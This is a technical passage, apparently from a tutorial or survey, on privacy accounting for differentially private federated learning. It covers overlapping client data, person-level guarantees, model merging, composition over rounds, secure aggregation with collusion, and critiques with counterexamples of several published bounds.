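$$\mu_{\text{average}} = \frac{m\Delta/k}{\Delta/(\mu\sqrt{k})} = \frac{m\,\mu}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

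With ten copies among 100 clients, this is 10/√100 = 1. This is an upper limit, since the ten updates may not all shift in the same direction. It equals the guarantee of a single client only because the noise of 100 clients makes up for the ten copies. With 20 copies it would be 2.

| Clients | Average copies of an image | μ, joint view | μ, average-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
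| 25 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The joint view is the relevant one for this paper because Bhaskar and colleagues assume that an adversarial server sees every client model and that outsiders can read the messages on the network.

Both columns rise with the number of clients, because every new client brings another 10% of the same images. Bhaskar and colleagues compare these four settings to argue that more clients make the model more accurate at the same privacy budget. Each client's budget is the same across the settings, but an image's total budget grows with the number of clients that hold it. For MNIST they state ε = 2.93. If a client's whole training run is about 0.7-GDP, which matches that ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, ten copies of an image raise its total to about 2.2-GDP, or ε ≈ 11.

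Bhaskar and colleagues also describe their guarantee as one for each client's dataset, and that version still holds. An attacker who already knows that nine other clients have a copy of a record, and wants to find out whether client 7 has the tenth, faces the full noise in client 7's update. But a person whose record is in the data would want to know whether an attacker can detect the record at all, and that attacker can combine evidence from all ten updates.

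### From copies of a record to a person's records

A patient with records at several hospitals usually has a different record at each. The calculation is the same as for $m$ identical records, because Δ bounds the effect of any change to a record.

In *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Marathe, Kanani and colleagues (2022) give the example of a patient who visits different hospitals for different ailments. Record-level privacy hides only one of the patient's records. Client-level privacy from a trusted server hides the participation of one hospital, while the others still contribute the patient's data. The paper therefore uses person-level DP, which compares a training run that includes a person's data across all clients with one that includes none of them.

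If a person has data at several clients, the privacy losses at those clients accumulate, in the worst case like the losses from extra training steps. Marathe and colleagues call this "horizontal composition".

If a person has $r_i$ records at client $i$, the rule for groups gives $r_i\mu_i$ at that client, and the clients then combine as before:

$$\mu_{\text{person}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (r_i\,\mu_i)^2}.$$

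A patient with three records at one hospital, two at another and one at a third, all with μ = 1, has a combined μ of √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.7 against an observer who sees all the updates. It would be 6 if all six records were at one hospital and √6 ≈ 2.4 if they were at six. Spreading the records out lowers μ because each hospital adds its own noise, whereas a single hospital adds only one draw of noise to cover all six. In all three cases, μ is at most 6/√k against an observer who sees only the average, because the six records move the average by at most 6Δ/k wherever they are.

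Marathe and colleagues propose two ways to handle people who have several records at the same client. The first finds the person with the most records in each training batch and adds enough noise to hide a group of that size. This requires a lot of noise, since two records per person already halve the available privacy budget. The second clips the gradient of each record, averages the clipped gradients for each person, then sums these averages over people and adds noise. A person then contributes at most one clipped gradient to each batch, however many records they have. However, people with many records appear in more batches, which the privacy accounting must include. Both methods require a client to know which of its own records belong to the same person, but not to match people across clients.

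The loss *across* clients remains. To compensate for it, Marathe and colleagues cut the number of rounds from $R$ to $R/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of clients in each round, but this is not enough. In their accounting, the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of noisy steps that use a person's data. With $s$ clients, each round has $s$ times as many of these steps, so keeping the loss constant requires $R/s$ rounds. After $R/\sqrt{s}$ rounds, the loss is still $s^{1/4}$ times as large as intended.

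Marathe and colleagues ran experiments with 16 clients, for which this factor is 2, and spread every person's records evenly over all 16, so the worst case applies. Compared with record-level privacy, the group method lost 15% on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, and 18% on a dataset of lines from Shakespeare's plays. The averaging method lost 22% on FEMNIST and did much worse on Shakespeare, where a person has 4,484 records on average. With correct accounting, the losses would have been larger. They also tried the right correction, adding noise for 16 times as many steps, and it consistently gave worse models.

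Liu and colleagues assume one record per person but discuss two exceptions. A student may enrol twice at the same school, which the school can handle alone by protecting the student's records as a group. A person may also have credit cards at different banks. This case is harder because the calculation requires knowing which banks hold the person's data and what privacy target each bank uses.

In the earlier example of hospitals A, B and C with ε = 1, 2 and 8, a patient of both A and C has ε = 9, and a patient of all three has ε = 11, rather than the 8 given by the largest-ε rule. When one client has a much weaker guarantee than the others, overlap adds little to ε for its patients. Overlap matters most when many clients have similar budgets. With 100 clients at ε = 1, the rule gives 1, but simple addition guarantees only ε = 10 for somebody whose data are at ten of them.

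### Averaging models trained on the same data

The overlap is complete if all the models are trained on the same dataset. This is not useful in federated learning, but a company might train several private models on one dataset with different amounts of noise and later want a model with a privacy level in between, for example because a regulation has changed. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026) studies how to produce such a model from the existing ones without training again.

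When $m = k$, the formulas for the joint view and the average-only view both give $\sqrt{k}\,\mu$. Averaging four 1-GDP models trained on the same data gives a 2-GDP model, even if the four models stay secret. The average has half as much noise as each model, but one record can influence it just as much.

Unequal models make the point more sharply. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity with sensitivity Δ, one with noise Δ (1-GDP) and the other with noise Δ/3 (3-GDP). The guarantee of a weighted average depends on the weights:

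| Weight on the 1-GDP model | Weight on the 3-GDP model | μ of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

The last average is less private than either model and reveals exactly as much as publishing both, since √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2. It is also the most accurate of the three because it has the least noise. An average is therefore not always at least as private as even the least private model in it.

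These figures depend on knowing that the noise is Gaussian and how large it is. Yin and colleagues prove that if we know only each model's privacy guarantee, a linear combination of the models has no better guarantee than publishing all of them, and that this bound is exact for some mechanisms. For example, if one model's parameter is always 0 or 1 and the other's is always 0 or 2, their average is 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and each value reveals both parameters. Using the average-only formula $m\mu/\sqrt{k}$ therefore requires evidence about the noise itself, whereas $\sqrt{m}\,\mu$ holds for any μ-GDP clients.

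A second result covers merging rules that must work for every pair of training algorithms with given guarantees. Suppose the two models have $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, the target lies strictly between them, and δ is the same throughout. A deterministic rule can then meet the target only by ignoring the less private model. Yin and colleagues describe this as a no-free-lunch result that confines all such rules to something very close to the trivial solution, but that claim is too strong for randomised rules. With $\varepsilon_1 = 1$, $\varepsilon_2 = 8$, a target of 2 and a negligible δ, their condition excludes a rule only if changing the less private model can shift the output distribution by more than about 0.86 in total variation, which ranges from 0 to 1. Many randomised rules stay below that, although the result does not prove that they meet the target.

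For models trained with DP-SGD, Yin and colleagues compute the averaged model's privacy guarantee step by step, dividing the combined sensitivity by the combined noise as in the example above. Their proof assumes that every step uses the full dataset and that each model's noise is independent. It therefore does not cover random batches or averages of checkpoints from the same training run, which share their early noise.

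Their alternative is to publish one of the models at random. This needs only the privacy parameters, and it is never less private than the least private model, since the others remain secret. But it loses the noise reduction from averaging. On MNIST, averaging generally gave better accuracy for the same ε.

The privacy guarantee is much stronger when the models come from separate datasets. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, fine-tune one public model for several tasks, each on its own private dataset, and then average the results. They assume that each example belongs to at most one task. Publishing all the models is then differentially private with the largest ε and the largest δ of any single model, and the averaged model has the same guarantee because averaging is post-processing. The data for different tasks are strongly non-i.i.d., yet the guarantee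 is the same as for a shuffled dataset split into equal shares. Merging four models, each 1-GDP, gives 1-GDP if their datasets are separate and 2-GDP if they share one dataset, although the server averages them in the same way.

### How to check for overlap and budget for it

The simplest check on a published experiment is to add up the sizes of the clients' datasets. If the sum is larger than the number of distinct records, there must be overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues use 100 clients with 6,000 images each, or 600,000 in total, which is ten times the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues give 40 clients 1,500 MNIST images each, or 60,000 in total. They shuffle the images once and split them evenly, so the clients' datasets are disjoint.

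Clients' data can overlap even when their sizes add up to no more than the full dataset, as the case of ten clients shows. The code that assigns records to clients shows whether the data overlap. Shuffling the dataset once and splitting it gives disjoint clients, while drawing a separate random sample for each client gives overlap. In a simulation, one can also easily hash every record and count how many clients hold each one. This finds exact copies, but a benchmark can also contain different records from the same person, such as many characters in one author's handwriting. Finding those requires knowing which person each record came from.

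Real deployments need identifiers that are the same at every client, such as national health numbers. Clients cannot safely compare these numbers by sending hashes to the server, because the server can hash every possible number and look up the matches. Liu and colleagues suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that lets parties find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. They warn that this also reduces privacy. If a hospital learns that one of its patients is also on an addiction clinic's list, the check has disclosed something that the training was supposed to protect.

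We can often bound $m$ without matching people's records across clients. Hartmann and colleagues consider hospitals that each publish a private score based on one year of inpatient data. A patient spends each night in one hospital, so one person's data can affect at most 365 of the releases. Suppose there are 5,000 hospitals and each release is 0.05-GDP. Combining all 5,000 releases gives a GDP parameter of 0.05 × √5,000 ≈ 3.5, and combining 365 gives 0.96. Labelling the records and applying the rule for groups of 365 gives 18, because that method adds up the losses without using the independence of the noise.

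The limit depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets, as it does for single records. If the definition allows a person to be replaced by someone who attended entirely different hospitals, 730 releases can change instead of 365.

Hartmann and colleagues also suggest estimating the limit from the data when no public source supplies one, treating the number of places a person visits as non-private information. However, the largest number of clients that hold any one person's data can depend on a single person, so publishing it exactly gives that person no guarantee with finite ε. Fixing a limit in advance and enforcing it is safer, for instance by using a patient's records from at most two hospitals. Enforcement again requires some matching of records across hospitals, but a trusted registry could do this before training and tell the hospitals only which records to leave out.

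If each person's data sit at no more than m clients, guaranteeing μ-GDP against an observer who sees every update requires each client to provide $\mu/\sqrt{m}$-GDP per person, which takes √m times as much noise. If 100 hospitals want 1-GDP for patients who may attend up to four of them, each hospital must provide 0.5-GDP per patient, which doubles the standard deviation of its noise from Δ to 2Δ. Here Δ must bound the effect of all of a patient's records at that hospital, for example through the per-person averaging of Marathe and colleagues. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, a standard deviation of 0.4Δ per hospital is enough, provided all 100 hospitals add their noise.

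If training starts from a pretrained model, a person's data may also be in the pretraining set. Yin and colleagues pretrain without privacy on half of CIFAR-10 and fine-tune privately on the other half, and they state that the guarantee covers only the second half. If someone's data are in both halves, the noise added during fine-tuning does not protect what the starting model already reveals about them. The same is true of a hospital's patients if its consortium starts from a model that the hospital trained earlier on their data.

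A wrong guess about $m$ weakens the guarantee gradually. Noise that gives 1-GDP to people at four clients gives 1.5-GDP to someone at nine.

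## Adding up the privacy loss over many rounds

A model trained for many rounds has a weaker privacy guarantee than a single round of averaging. Each client trains on the same records in every round, which adds to the privacy loss for those records. The post-processing property does not prevent this, because each round uses the clients' data again. Each round also starts from a global model that depends on all earlier updates.

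Suppose the 100 hospitals in the running example train for 20 rounds, and each adds fresh noise every round, still with standard deviation Δ. Each update is 1-GDP on its own, but the server can analyse all 2,000 together.

### Why the other clients still drop out

As before, we compare two datasets that differ in one record at hospital 7. In round 1, the factors of the other 99 hospitals cancel. Round 2 looks harder because hospital 8, whose data are the same in both cases, now starts from a global model that contains hospital 7's first update. The distribution of hospital 8's second update therefore depends on the changed record.

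The solution is to condition on everything the server has already seen. Let $h_t$ be the history before round $t$, meaning all earlier updates and global models, and let $S_t$ be the set of clients that take part in round $t$. The probability density of everything the server sees is a product over rounds and clients:

$$\prod_t \prod_{i \in S_t} p_i(u_{i,t} \mid D_i, h_t).$$

The history determines the global model from which hospital 8 starts. Given $h_t$, hospital 8's update therefore has the same distribution whichever dataset is the real one, and its factor cancels. Only hospital 7's factors remain:

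$$\prod_{t:\, 7 \in S_t} \frac{p_7(u_{7,t} \mid D_7, h_t)}{p_7(u_{7,t} \mid D_7', h_t)}.$$

Hospital 8's later updates do contain information about the record, but the server already had all of it from hospital 7's earlier updates.

*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (Pautrel, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a server that sees every global model, every client message and the list of participants in each round. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of clients. As in the single-round case, the clients' datasets must be disjoint but need not be i.i.d.

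The loss for a record thus grows with the number of rounds in which its own client takes part. If each round is μ-GDP and the client takes part in $R$ rounds, the total is $\sqrt{R}\,\mu$. With μ = 1, a hospital that joins 5 of the 20 rounds has a total of √5 ≈ 2.2. When the server selects clients at random, nobody knows in advance how many rounds a hospital will join, so Pautrel and colleagues state their bound for a client that takes part in every round. If the server capped participation at five rounds, it could guarantee every client a total of at most 2.2. The total is larger for a patient whose records are held by several clients. A patient with one record at each of four hospitals has a total of √(4 × 20) ≈ 8.9 after 20 rounds in which all four take part.

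The argument holds only if every round uses fresh noise. Reused noise would cancel when one output is subtracted from another, just as noise shared between clients does. Anything a client carries over from earlier training must also come from noisy outputs. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, adds no privacy loss if the client computes it from noisy gradients. Some optimisers also occasionally compute an exact gradient over the whole dataset. Pautrel and colleagues point out that this uses the data again, so it needs its own noise and must be counted in the total privacy loss.

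### Twenty rounds of the running example

If every hospital takes part in all 20 rounds, the guarantee for each record is √20 ≈ 4.5-GDP instead of 1-GDP.

| | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 4.4 |
| 20 rounds, combined as GDP | 4.5 | 28 |
| 20 rounds, plain addition | not applicable | 101 |

Adding twenty (4.4, 10⁻⁵) guarantees gives ε = 88, but it also raises δ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁵, each round has to use δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, where the ε of a 1-GDP update is about 5. Adding the twenty unrounded values of ε gives the 101.

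The GDP figure is much smaller but still a very weak guarantee. At μ = 4.5, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the record up to 99.8% of the time.

To reach 1-GDP for the whole run, each hospital has to make each round 1/√20 ≈ 0.22-GDP by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5Δ. A hospital that instead added up the ε and δ of each round would need about 18Δ, four times as much, to state the same overall ε and δ.

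### Setting the noise once for the whole run

With DP-SGD, the hospital adds noise at every training step, so the accountant counts steps. It computes ε for the whole run from the noise level, the share of the records in each batch, the total number of steps and δ. Before training starts, the hospital tries different noise levels until the accountant returns the target ε. It then uses that noise level at every step of every round.

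The number of steps is the number of rounds times the number of local steps per round. The server sees only the result of each round's local training, but the accountant treats every noisy gradient as if the client had published it.

The random choice of batches makes a large difference. Let $m$ be the number of records at the client, $B$ the batch size and $N$ the total number of steps. Let $\mu_0$ be the GDP parameter that one step would have if the observer knew which records were in the batch. For long runs, the central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues gives

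$$\mu_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{B}{m}\sqrt{2N\left(e^{\mu_0^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3\mu_0}{2}\right) + 3\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\mu_0}{2}\right) - 2\right)}.$$

A hospital with 1,000 records that uses batches of 50 and runs 20 steps per round, enough for about one pass through its data, takes 400 steps over 20 rounds. For a total of 1-GDP, the formula gives $\mu_0 \approx 0.71$, so the noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the largest change that replacing one record can make to the batch gradient. If the server knew the batches, each step would have to be 0.05-GDP, and the standard deviation would have to be 20 times that change.

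Pautrel and colleagues use the formula only to interpret the guarantee, and set the noise with a numerical accountant that gives an upper bound on the privacy loss. Under the formula, a clinic with 100 records has ten times the μ of a hospital with 1,000 if both use the same noise and the same number of steps, so a single figure for all the clients has to be the smallest client's.

Sampling random batches improves privacy because each client keeps its batch secret. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) counts both batch sampling and the random selection of clients as sources of privacy. But the server knows which clients it picked, so client selection protects only against observers who do not know which clients took part.

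The same work lets each record have its own total budget. One earlier approach drops a record from training once its budget runs out, but the model may forget what it learned from records dropped early. Liu, Lou and colleagues instead sample records with small budgets less often, so all the budgets run out together at the end of training.

Privacy accounting should also convert to (ε, δ) only once, after the last round. PriRFed, an earlier method, reduces each client's training in a round to one (ε, δ) pair and then combines the rounds with the advanced composition formula. Pautrel and colleagues reach the same stated budget with five to six times less noise. In their synthetic experiments, this brought the training objective 10 to 27 times closer to its best achievable value.

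### How to recognise a per-round ε

Some papers state the ε of one round as if it were the guarantee of the trained model. Liang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy as a Perk*, name two earlier papers on wireless federated learning that considered the privacy loss of a single round only. There are several signs:

- The formula for the noise contains ε, δ and the sensitivity, but not the number of rounds.
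- The paper reports the same ε for runs of different lengths without changing the noise.
- The code creates a new accountant each time a client starts a round, which resets the count to zero.

A reader can often work out the total privacy loss from the per-round figures. Suppose a paper reports ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per round for Gaussian noise on each update, with 100 rounds of training. Each round is about 0.27-GDP, so the whole run is 2.7-GDP, or ε ≈ 14 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

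### Bounds that stop growing

Under ordinary composition, the privacy loss grows without limit as training continues. Chen, Liang and Tu (2026), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning*, object that composition assumes an observer who sees every intermediate model, so it overestimates the loss when the observer sees only the final one. In that case, the noise of all the later rounds obscures the effect of a record in round 1.

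*Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* tries to turn this into a bound that approaches a constant. The proof uses a technique called shifted interpolation:

1. Start two training runs from the same model, one on dataset $D$ and one on a neighbouring dataset $D'$. Call their global models $w_t$ and $w'_t$. In each round, the clients' training turns $w_t$ into $\phi(w_t)$ or $w'_t$ into $\phi'(w'_t)$, and the averaged noise $z_t$ comes on top.
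2. Define a third, imaginary sequence that starts with the $D'$ run and ends exactly at the last model of the $D$ run: $\tilde w_{t+1} = \lambda_{t+1}\,\phi(w_t) + (1-\lambda_{t+1})\,\phi'(\tilde w_t) + z_t$. The weights λ lie between 0 and 1, and the last one is 1.
3. In each round, the imaginary sequence becomes easier to tell from the $D'$ run only by the distance it moves towards the $D$ run in that round, divided by that round's noise. These contributions combine like GDP parameters, as the square root of a sum of squares.
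4. Choose the weights to make this sum small. Closing a gap in ten equal parts contributes only a tenth as much to the sum of squares as closing it in one round.

Training widens the gap while the imaginary sequence closes it. The changed record adds to the gap in every round, and local training can stretch the existing gap. The proof limits this stretching by assuming smooth losses, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. With learning rate $\eta$, $K$ local steps can then stretch a gap by a factor of at most $\rho = (1+\eta L)^K$.

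If the learning rate in round $t$, counting from 0, is η/(t+1), the paper's bound on μ for the last model after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{2 - 1/T}$ times the μ of the first averaged model. That first μ already includes the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ from averaging the noise of $k$ clients. For $T$ = 20, $\sqrt{2 - 1/T}$ is about 1.4, while $\sqrt{T}$ is about 4.5.

This comparison is misleading, because the 4.5 assumes that a record can have the same effect in every round. Under the falling learning rate it cannot. The per-round figures in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* show the record's largest possible effect shrinking as 1/(t+1), while the noise stays the same. Ordinary composition then gives a factor of

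$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{400}} \approx 1.26,$$

and it never exceeds 1.28 however long training lasts. This is better than 1.4, and it also covers observers who see every round. In the running example, if the hospitals start at 1-GDP, lower their learning rate in this way and keep their noise at Δ, all 20 rounds together are 1.26-GDP even against the server. The cost is slower learning: the 20 shrinking updates can move the model only as far as 3.6 full-sized ones, with the full amount of noise in each.

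The paper also claims a much more useful bound for a constant learning rate, at most $\sqrt{(\rho+1)/(\rho-1)}$ times the first-round μ however many rounds are run, but this claim is false. A loss that is linear in the parameters is a counterexample. It is smooth for any value of $L$, and each record pushes the model in the same direction by the same amount in every round. If changing one client's only record moves the average by $g$ per round, then after $T$ rounds the last model has moved by $Tg$, while the accumulated noise has grown only by a factor of √T. The μ for the last model alone is therefore √T times the first-round μ, as ordinary composition predicts. For ρ = 1.5, the claimed limit is 2.2 times the first-round μ, but the true factor is 4.5 after 20 rounds and 10 after 100.

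The formula also gives a stronger guarantee when $L$ is larger, which should never happen because a larger $L$ allows a wider class of losses. The error is in the choice of weights. They must not exceed 1, but with two rounds and ρ = 2, the proof's best choice for the first weight is 1.2, which amounts to a negative distance between two models. With valid weights and a constant learning rate, the best choice is 1 in every round, which gives √T again. The linear example also rules out the paper's constant bound for FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that pulls each client's model back towards the last global model.

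The paper's experiments show leakage levelling off in some neural networks. In one experiment, an attacker intercepts parameters and tries to identify ten target clients among 100. Without noise, the success rate reaches 100% by round 600. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it stays between 20% and 40% up to round 1,000. This is useful evidence about one attack on one kind of model, but it cannot replace a proof because a better attack could still succeed.

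### Who sees only the last model

Even a correct bound of this kind would cover few observers in ordinary FedAvg, because clients see the global model in every round they join. A hospital that joins all 20 rounds can subtract each global model from the next to get 20 noisy averages of the updates, each with fresh noise. If a record has a similar effect each time, averaging these differences reduces the noise by a factor of √20, which is where the √T in ordinary composition comes from. The server can learn even more when it receives the individual updates.

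*Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* aims to protect the global model that the server sends back to the clients, but its theorems compare only the final global models of the two runs. The resulting guarantee covers an outsider who sees only the final model. To cover the hospitals as well, the system would have to hide the intermediate models from them, for example by running local training inside secure hardware. Otherwise, a paper can report two privacy losses, one for the public and one for the participants, where the second counts every round.

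### Bounded parameters in the wireless results

Two recent papers on wireless federated learning also prove that the privacy loss levels off. In the systems they study, devices transmit their updates at the same time, so the radio signals add up in the air and the channel noise serves as the privacy noise. Liang and colleagues protect a client's whole dataset, while Chen and colleagues protect single records. To prove their results, both assume smooth loss functions and an outside attacker who sees only the final model. Chen and colleagues also describe the clients' data as i.i.d., but their privacy theorem does not use this assumption.

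Both also assume that the model parameters always stay inside a region of limited diameter $D$, so the two runs can never be further apart than $D$. The noise in the last round has to hide at most that gap, stretched by one round of local training, plus the new gap from that round. This puts a fixed limit on the privacy loss for any number of rounds. The assumption also handles linear losses, since the models cannot drift apart forever. Liang and colleagues call the bounded region the key technical condition, and note that their bound again grows with every round as $D$ goes to infinity.

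The limit may take a very long time to matter. When all $n$ clients take part and the devices compensate exactly for the channel, the bound of Liang and colleagues stops growing after about

$$\left(1 + (1+\eta L)^{Q}\,\frac{D\,n}{2\eta c}\right)^2$$

rounds, where $Q$ is the number of local steps, η the learning rate and $c$ the clipping threshold. The fraction is the diameter divided by the furthest that changing one client's update can move the average. If the region is 1,000 times as wide as that distance, the bound keeps growing for at least a million rounds. In the main experiments of Liang and colleagues, with 50 devices and 50 rounds, the limit could take effect only if $D$ were below about 0.1, for a network with 582,026 parameters.

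The algorithm must also keep the model inside the region. Gaussian noise can move the parameters any distance, so the server must move the model back whenever it leaves. This step is post-processing and does not increase the privacy loss, but the update rules given by Liang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues omit it, so only ordinary composition applies to them.

Liang and colleagues report ε divided by the square root of the number of parameters. Their default of 0.1 therefore corresponds to ε ≈ 76 for their network, a much weaker guarantee than ε = 0.1.

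## Deciding whether averaging adds privacy of its own

By the post-processing property, the average of the client models is at least as private as the individual models. This guarantee does not account for the noise from other clients, which is also in the average and helps to hide one client's record from anyone who sees only the average.

For one round of Gaussian noise, the privacy gain from averaging follows from the formula for overlapping records, $m\mu/\sqrt{k}$. If each record is held by only one client ($m = 1$), the average of $k$ updates that are each μ-GDP is $\mu/\sqrt{k}$-GDP, because the noise of all $k$ clients hides a change in one update. In the running example, the average is 0.1-GDP (1/√100), or about (0.34, 10⁻⁵)-DP, compared with (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP for a single hospital's update. An attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a record at most 6% of the time from the average,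 compared with 26% from a single update.

The hospitals could also use the gain to add less noise. If each one cut its noise from Δ to 0.1Δ, the average would still be 1-GDP, but each update on its own would be 10-GDP, which is almost no protection. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a secure aggregation protocol, calls this distributed differential privacy. Xu and colleagues split the noise among clients this way.

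Keeping the full noise protects the hospitals from the server but makes the average less accurate. The average then has 100 times the noise variance that a 1-GDP average needs. The same factor appears in the error bounds in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Auddy, Peng and Paul, 2026). For a fixed total number of records, the error from privacy noise is proportional to the number of clients, because each client must protect its messages from the server.

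### Unequal weights

If client $i$ has weight $w_i$, sensitivity $\Delta_i$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, a record at that client has the parameter

$$\mu_i = \frac{w_i\,\Delta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}}$$

in the average. The gain nearly vanishes for a dominant client. Suppose one hospital has a weight of 0.5, the other 99 share the remaining half equally, and all have sensitivity Δ and noise Δ. For a record at the large hospital, μ is

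$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 99\,(0.5/99)^2}} \approx 0.995.$$

The small hospitals' low weights shrink their noise to almost nothing. A record at one of these hospitals has μ ≈ 0.01 because the large hospital's noise hides it.

Unequal dataset sizes don't necessarily cause this problem. If a client's update is an average over its $n_i$ records, its sensitivity is proportional to $1/n_i$. The FedAvg weight is proportional to $n_i$, so $w_i\Delta_i$ is the same for every client. If each client's noise makes its update μ-GDP, the average is μ/√k-GDP for every record.

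Auddy and colleagues state this result for FedSGD, where each client sends one noisy gradient per round. Their lemma allows any weights, but the result holds only when the weights are proportional to the record counts $n_i$. The weights they recommend for accuracy are nearly proportional to $n_i^2$ when privacy noise dominates the error. With one hospital of 10,000 records and 99 hospitals of 1,000, those weights would give the large hospital's records 0.71μ instead of the 0.1μ that proportional weights give.

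### Who can rely on the smaller figure

The smaller figure holds only against observers who never see an individual client's model, so the system needs either a trusted server or secure aggregation. In plain FedAvg, the server reads hospital 7's update directly, so the guarantee against the server is still 1-GDP.

A paper can report one guarantee against the server and another against a third party who sees only the global models, as *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut, 2022) does. If the guarantee against the third party is ε, the guarantee against the server is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{M/l}$, where $M$ is the number of clients and $l$ is the fraction that takes part in each round. For 100 clients and $l$ = 0.2, the factor is about 22. Averaging the noise of 20 participants contributes √20 ≈ 4.5, and random client selection, which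 gives no protection against the server, contributes the remaining factor of 5.

The other hospitals have only a slight advantage over an outsider. Each can subtract its own update and noise from the sum, which leaves the noise of 99 hospitals instead of 100. If secure aggregation adds no noise, the sum has no differential privacy guarantee. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* shows this with an attack on single updates.

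### Collusion and dropouts

If 40 of the 100 hospitals give the server their updates, the server can subtract them from the sum. Only the noise of the other 60 hospitals then hides a record, so μ rises from 0.1 to 1/√60 ≈ 0.13. Even if 99 hospitals collude, μ rises only to 1, because the last hospital's own noise remains.

The noise-sharing version lacks this minimum protection. If each hospital adds noise with standard deviation 0.1Δ, 40 colluding hospitals raise μ from 1 to 1.29, and 99 raise it to 10. To guarantee 1-GDP despite 40 colluders, every hospital must add Δ/√60 ≈ 0.13Δ, about 29% more.

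A hospital that secretly skips its noise weakens the guarantee in the same way as one that reveals its noise. Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, suggests the same remedy of setting the noise so that the honest clients' share is enough for the guarantee. The extra noise needed grows quickly with the number of malicious clients, who can also stop the training from finishing properly.

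Dropouts matter most when each client adds only part of the noise. If each of 100 hospitals adds noise with standard deviation 0.1Δ and 20 fail to report, the sum has only 80% of the planned noise variance, and μ rises from 1 to 1.12. One remedy is to set the noise for a minimum number of participants and release nothing if fewer report. In Apple's system, described in *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022), each device sends the aggregation protocol the minimum number it requires.

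If $c$ clients collude and $d$ others drop out, the average has a parameter of $\mu/\sqrt{k-c-d}$. With 40 colluders and 20 dropouts among 100 hospitals, this is 0.16. *DMM*, by Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, presents a protocol for rounds in which fewer than half of the participants are corrupted or drop out. More than half of the noise variance then remains, so μ is at most √2 times its planned value. The paper calls this guarantee "local", although it covers only the noisy sum.

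### Why several local steps are harder

The calculation above assumes that a client adds noise to a finished update. With DP-SGD, the noise from the first step changes the point at which the client computes its second gradient. The final update is then no longer a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise, so the formula μ/√k does not apply directly.

The usual accounting treats every local step as published. It cannot show whether averaging adds privacy, because publishing every client's steps would reveal the individual models.

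Heikkilä proposes calculating the loss as if only the sums across clients were public:

1. At each local step, add up the noisy gradients of all $N$ clients. One record can move this sum by at most $C$, and the noise of all $N$ clients hides it.
2. Calculate the total privacy loss of publishing one such sum for each of the $S$ local steps.
3. The real aggregated update is the total of these $S$ sums times the learning rate, so it is post-processing.

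The analysis assumes an ideal trusted aggregator and disjoint client datasets. It also assumes that all clients take the same number of steps with the same learning rate and clipping threshold, although an appendix relaxes these conditions. For example, a client that takes twice as many steps can halve its clipping threshold, and each pair of steps then counts as one in the privacy accounting. The sum of the clients' noise must also have the same type of distribution as each client's share. This holds for Gaussian noise and for Skellam noise, which suits secure aggregation protocols because both use integers.

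However, the second step has a gap. Ordinary composition lets each computation depend on earlier outputs that the observer has seen, but Hospital 7's second gradient depends on its own model after the first step, which the published sums do not reveal. Heikkilä argues that each step is private for any fixed value of that hidden model. Changing a record also changes the probability of each value, though, and later gradients can expose that change.

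A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. In it, 100 hospitals train a model with one parameter. Each hospital takes two local steps on all its records, with noise of standard deviation $C$ per step. According to the theorem, the round is √2/10 ≈ 0.14-GDP. At hospital 7, 1,000 records have the same V-shaped loss, so each adds $+C$ or $-C$ to the gradient, depending on which side of the tip the parameter is on. The gradients at the other hospitals are constant.

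We can place the tip so that hospital 7's noisy first step lands to the left of it 31% of the time without the target record and 69% of the time with it. In the second step, the 1,000 records all push in the same direction, so hospital 7's contribution differs by $2{,}000C$ between left and right. The combined noise of all the hospitals is only about $14C$, so the other 99 hospitals' noise does not hide the first step, and anyone who sees the total can tell which side it landed on. An attacker who guesses from the side makes each kind of error 31% of the time, as at μ = 1. A 0.14-GDP guarantee would keep both errors at 47% or more.

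The proof by Noble and colleagues has the same gap, since it treats the noise in an average of multi-step updates as simply Gaussian.

### What can be proved, and what extra steps are worth

Under some assumptions about the loss, a small difference between two models does not grow. For FedAvg with several local steps, Auddy and colleagues claim μ/√k if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the learning rate is small. Each local step then brings the two models closer together, which rules out the V-shaped example. Neural networks do not meet these conditions.

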